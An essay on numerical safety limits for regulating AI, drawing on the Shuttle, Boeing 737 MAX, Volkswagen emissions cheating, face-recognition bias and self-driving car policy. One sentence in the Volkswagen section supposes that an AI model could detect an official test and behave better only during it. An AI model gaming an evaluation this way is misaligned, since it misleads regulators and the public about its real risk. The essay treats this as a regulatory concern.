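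NASA also changed what counted as a failure. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade in an engine as a failure. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, some at NASA proposed counting only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI developer could do much the same by counting only the errors that reach a patient.

The Shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger disaster, and officials took those successes as evidence of safety. A later NASA analysis put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). If so, the chance of 24 successes in a row was only about 7%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. NASA eventually cut the risk almost tenfold,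 but only after accidents had exposed the main dangers.

The Shuttle case shows the danger of numbers that nobody checks, but it gives little reason to do without them. NASA's officials had defended using "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability. Because the managers had also stated a figure, Feynman could compare it with the record and with what the engineers believed.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

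In the 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. During certification, Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. The FAA allows major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. A catastrophic rating would also have triggered the rule against designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

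Boeing gave the lower rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Boeing tested this assumption on pilots in a simulator. Boeing made the tail surface move as MCAS would move it, but didn't simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to diagnose at once, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

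Boeing had contrary evidence. FAA guidance allows pilots about four seconds to recognise and react to this kind of failure. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

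After the first crash, the FAA calculated what would happen if nobody fixed MCAS. Assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly, it forecast more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019, but the second crash came in March. If the forecast rises in proportion to the share of pilots who respond wrongly, an assumption of 1 in 10 would have given about 150 crashes. Even an accurate forecast would not have been enough to ground the fleet, because no rule required the FAA to do so when it forecast 15 crashes.

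Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the certification afterwards and concluded that Boeing had broken no rules. The committee's staff took this as proof that the rules were flawed.

AI developers often make a similar assumption when they rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a triage tool misses 4 emergencies in 1,000. If nurses catch 99% of those misses, 4 emergencies in 100,000 go uncorrected. If they catch only 80%, the number rises to 80.

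### Volkswagen's emissions test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on official emissions tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software recognised a test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma and other lung diseases.

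The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, when the cars had been on sale since 2008. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, had raised questions about the cars' emissions, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation. Within days of announcing the violation, the EPA said it would start screening for such software.

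An AI developer could unintentionally break a legal limit in this way if its model detected the official test and behaved better during it.

### Gaming a vague standard

Supporters of numerical limits can reply that companies also game vague standards, and that this gaming is harder for outsiders to notice. Volkswagen needed secret software because the law set a figure. If the law had required only "acceptable" emissions, the company could have argued openly that its cars complied, and the university's measurements would have led to a debate instead of a prosecution. The Nimrod's safety case had no numerical limit to evade, but the people who wrote it still treated it as paperwork.

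This reply is persuasive about detecting cheating but weaker about how often companies cheat, because a company that successfully evades a vague standard leaves little to find. A number also gives a company a precise target to design for, as the emissions test did. The better comparison is between a vague standard and a number that somebody checks, and regulators have several ways to check one.

The first is **independent testing**, by people whom the company neither chooses nor pays directly. Such testing exposed Volkswagen, but it would have been less likely to catch Boeing's error unless the testers had also questioned the assumptions about pilots. Testers therefore need access to the company's safety analysis as well as the product.

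Unannounced audits make it harder for companies to prepare for the test. A regulator could buy an AI service under an ordinary customer's name and mix its test cases with real requests. It would have to change the cases regularly, and some services, such as hospital software, are hard to buy anonymously.

Regulators can also compare estimates with in-service data. Suppose a company estimates one failure in 100,000 uses, and two occur in the first 10,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more failures that soon would be only about 1 in 200, so the regulator could reasonably demand an explanation without waiting for a third. Near misses are useful evidence too. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Officials reasoned that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and called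 this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers hadn't intended the seals to erode at all.

Penalties have to be large because inspectors catch only some offenders. If a company would gain £50 million by understating a risk and has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, the fine must exceed £500 million to remove the incentive. Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, or about $7,300 per car, in addition to its other settlements. But heavy fines for every wrong estimate would give companies a reason to avoid making estimates, as NASA did after Apollo. A law could require the estimate, treat honest errors leniently, and reserve the heaviest penalties for hiding evidence such as the ten-second simulator result.

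### Averages and unequal harm

A company can meet a numerical limit honestly and still harm one group far more than another. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police used to search a national database of photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the software wrongly returned a match for someone who wasn't in the database at these rates:

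| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Suppose 85% of searches were for white people, 10% for Asian people and 5% for Black people. The average rate would be about 0.7%, so the software would meet a 1% limit even though the rate for Black people was more than five times the limit. A separate limit for Black people would reveal the problem, but not that it mainly affects Black women. The Home Office said it had bought replacement software that showed no statistically significant bias in tests, so face recognition does not have to produce this gap.

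The simplest remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately, as NIST does for biometric logins. The main difficulty is collecting enough test data. Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 searches without an error for a single group, and 18,000 for three ethnic groups, each divided into men and women. Dividing these further into four age bands raises the total to 72,000, and the tester has to find enough older Asian women, for example, who agree to take part and to have their ethnicity recorded.

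Good systems would also fail the test more often, because they would have to pass in every group. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 in every group, ten times better than the limit, has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 searches without an error in one group, but only about a 17% chance of doing so in all six. The regulator could instead allow three errors in 7,800 searches per group, which would give about the same assurance that the software meets the limit. The software would then have about a 95% chance of passing in all six groups, but the test would need 46,800 searches in total instead of 18,000.

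A developer can also meet group limits by making the software require a closer resemblance before it declares a match for anyone, but the police then miss more of the people they are looking for. A law with group limits also needs a limit on missed matches, or an explicit decision that fewer false accusations are worth some lost leads.

### How safe people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that people want machines to be much safer than humans. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some were asked about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the same share of people to tolerate the risk. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about one-hundredth of today's.

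Such answers may change when people have time to think. For its 2026 consultation on self-driving vehicles, the British government commissioned six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, half of them for drivers and half for non-drivers. Participants heard from experts, discussed accident figures and judged driving scenarios. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports how their views of the "careful and competent" driver standard changed:

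| Is it a reasonable standard for automated vehicles? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The change is large, but the organisers may have caused part of it. Support grew when they showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent drivers well above average. Without that explanation, participants disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. One thought that half of all drivers qualified, while others wanted a standard equal to the best 5%. Most rejected the average driver as a standard. The sample was also too small and unrepresentative to show what the country thinks.

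The accident figures mostly reinforced what participants already believed. Those who trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, and those who didn't thought it was high. If a government simply asked the public for an acceptable death rate, the answers would therefore depend heavily on how it presented the question.

Participants agreed more about who should be in charge. They wanted the government to set the standard and someone independent to check it, and they distrusted information from manufacturers. When asked what evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

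### Consent and who gets the benefit

Most participants in the driver groups thought that most drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester workshop for non-drivers did. People who walk or take the bus bear much of the risk from cars without getting the convenience, so it is unsurprising that they judged the present level of safety more harshly.

The same problem arises with driverless taxis. Passengers choose to ride and benefit from it, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the taxi hasn't agreed to the risk. British safety guidance already makes a similar distinction by tolerating a higher risk of death for workers than for the public. An AI regulator could set a stricter limit for bystanders than for users, or for job applicants than for the employers who choose the software.

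Consent also requires an honest estimate of the risk. If the engineers were right, someone who agreed to fly on the Shuttle because of the managers' estimate would have faced a risk about 1,000 times as high as the one they had accepted. Consent means little when people have no alternative. A patient whose only local clinic uses an AI triage tool must accept the tool or go without care.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for permission, so someone has to decide for them. Whoever does should at least have to give reasons to the people who bear the risk, and most candidates for that role do this poorly in some respect.

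### Who should choose the number

Legislators have the strongest claim to set these numbers, because the choice is about whose injuries to accept for what benefit, and voters can remove legislators from office. But legislators amend laws slowly, and few of them could say what false-match rate a border system needs.

Expert agencies know more than legislators and can revise a figure without a new law, as NIST did when it made its limit on false matches ten times stricter. They can also become too close to the companies they regulate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused the FAA of this in its oversight of Boeing.

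Standards bodies are good at specifying tests so that different laboratories get the same result. They are poorly suited to deciding how many people may be hurt, because company employees do much of the work and the public has little say. Companies know their own products best, but they profit from a lenient limit.

Dividing the task would use each body for what it does well. Britain is doing something similar for self-driving vehicles, though without a numerical limit. Parliament put the comparison with careful and competent drivers into the 2024 Act. The transport department then drafted more detailed principles and consulted the public on them until September 2026. The department plans to seek Parliament's approval for them in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body.

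Legislators might require an AI triage tool to leave no group of patients worse off than they are now, and set the maximum yearly risk that patients may face. A health regulator would turn these requirements into limits on missed emergencies, publish its reasoning and invite challenges. A standards body would specify the test, and the company would supply the evidence. The regulator would still make value judgements, such as how much an unnecessary trip to hospital matters, but patients would know that the regulator was responsible for them.

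### What meeting the number does in court

Suppose the law lets a triage tool miss no more than 1 emergency in 1,000. A tool that misses 1 in 1,200 sends a patient home, and the patient dies. Whether the family can win compensation depends on the legal effect of meeting the limit.

Compliance could be a complete defence, in which case the family loses. American law comes close to this for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. The limit could instead be a minimum, so that missing it counts heavily against the company but meeting it doesn't settle the case. That is the usual American rule for product design. The EU's new product liability law, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, is similar. Courts will presume a product is defective if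 it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, but they won't presume it is safe because it complies.

The weakest option is to treat the number only as evidence. British courts treat the Highway Code, the official rules and advice for road users, this way. Breaking it doesn't by itself make a driver liable, but either side can rely on it. Levy and Perl hope that courts will use certified failure rates as a benchmark, which could fit either of the last two options.

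Insurers would prefer a clear rule. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps* reports that many respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the safety principles for self-driving vehicles should define acceptable levels of risk, partly to help insurers. One complained that the principles lacked measurable safety parameters. A complete defence for meeting the target would give companies and insurers the most certainty, but injured people would bear the cost of every permitted failure.

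Protecting companies from claims when they meet the limit would also remove a reason to improve. Suppose a company's tool causes 20 harmful errors a year and the average claim is £50,000. If the company has to pay, it loses £1 million a year, so it would spend £300,000 a year to halve the errors and save £500,000. If meeting the limit protects it from claims, the same spending saves it nothing. The law can instead allow a company to sell a product with a known failure rate and still make it pay for the failures.

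### Keeping a minimum from becoming the goal

Even if meeting the limit isn't a complete defence, a company may stop improving once it has met it. Customers often can't tell a product that barely passes from one that passes easily, and a competitor that spends less on safety can charge less. One driver in the Leicester workshops similarly expected operators of self-driving cars to make the service "amazing to get people hooked" and then let it decline.

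British safety law imposes a continuing duty to reduce risk where practicable. Such a duty gives the company a reason to keep improving the triage tool after it meets the limit. If a cheap extra check would cut missed emergencies from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 5,000, the company would have to add it. The limit would still bar products that are too dangerous, so the company couldn't use high costs as an excuse for missing 1 emergency in 20.

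The duty brings back the disputes about judgement that a number was supposed to avoid, but only over improvements beyond the limit. It also needs an inspector who knows which improvements are available, or a rule that makes companies report them.

Regulators could instead tighten the limit as technology improves. This is simpler to enforce, but a company that expects its best result to become next year's requirement has a reason to hide the result or delay the improvement. Announcing the limits several years ahead would weaken that incentive, because a company's progress would not immediately tighten its own limit.
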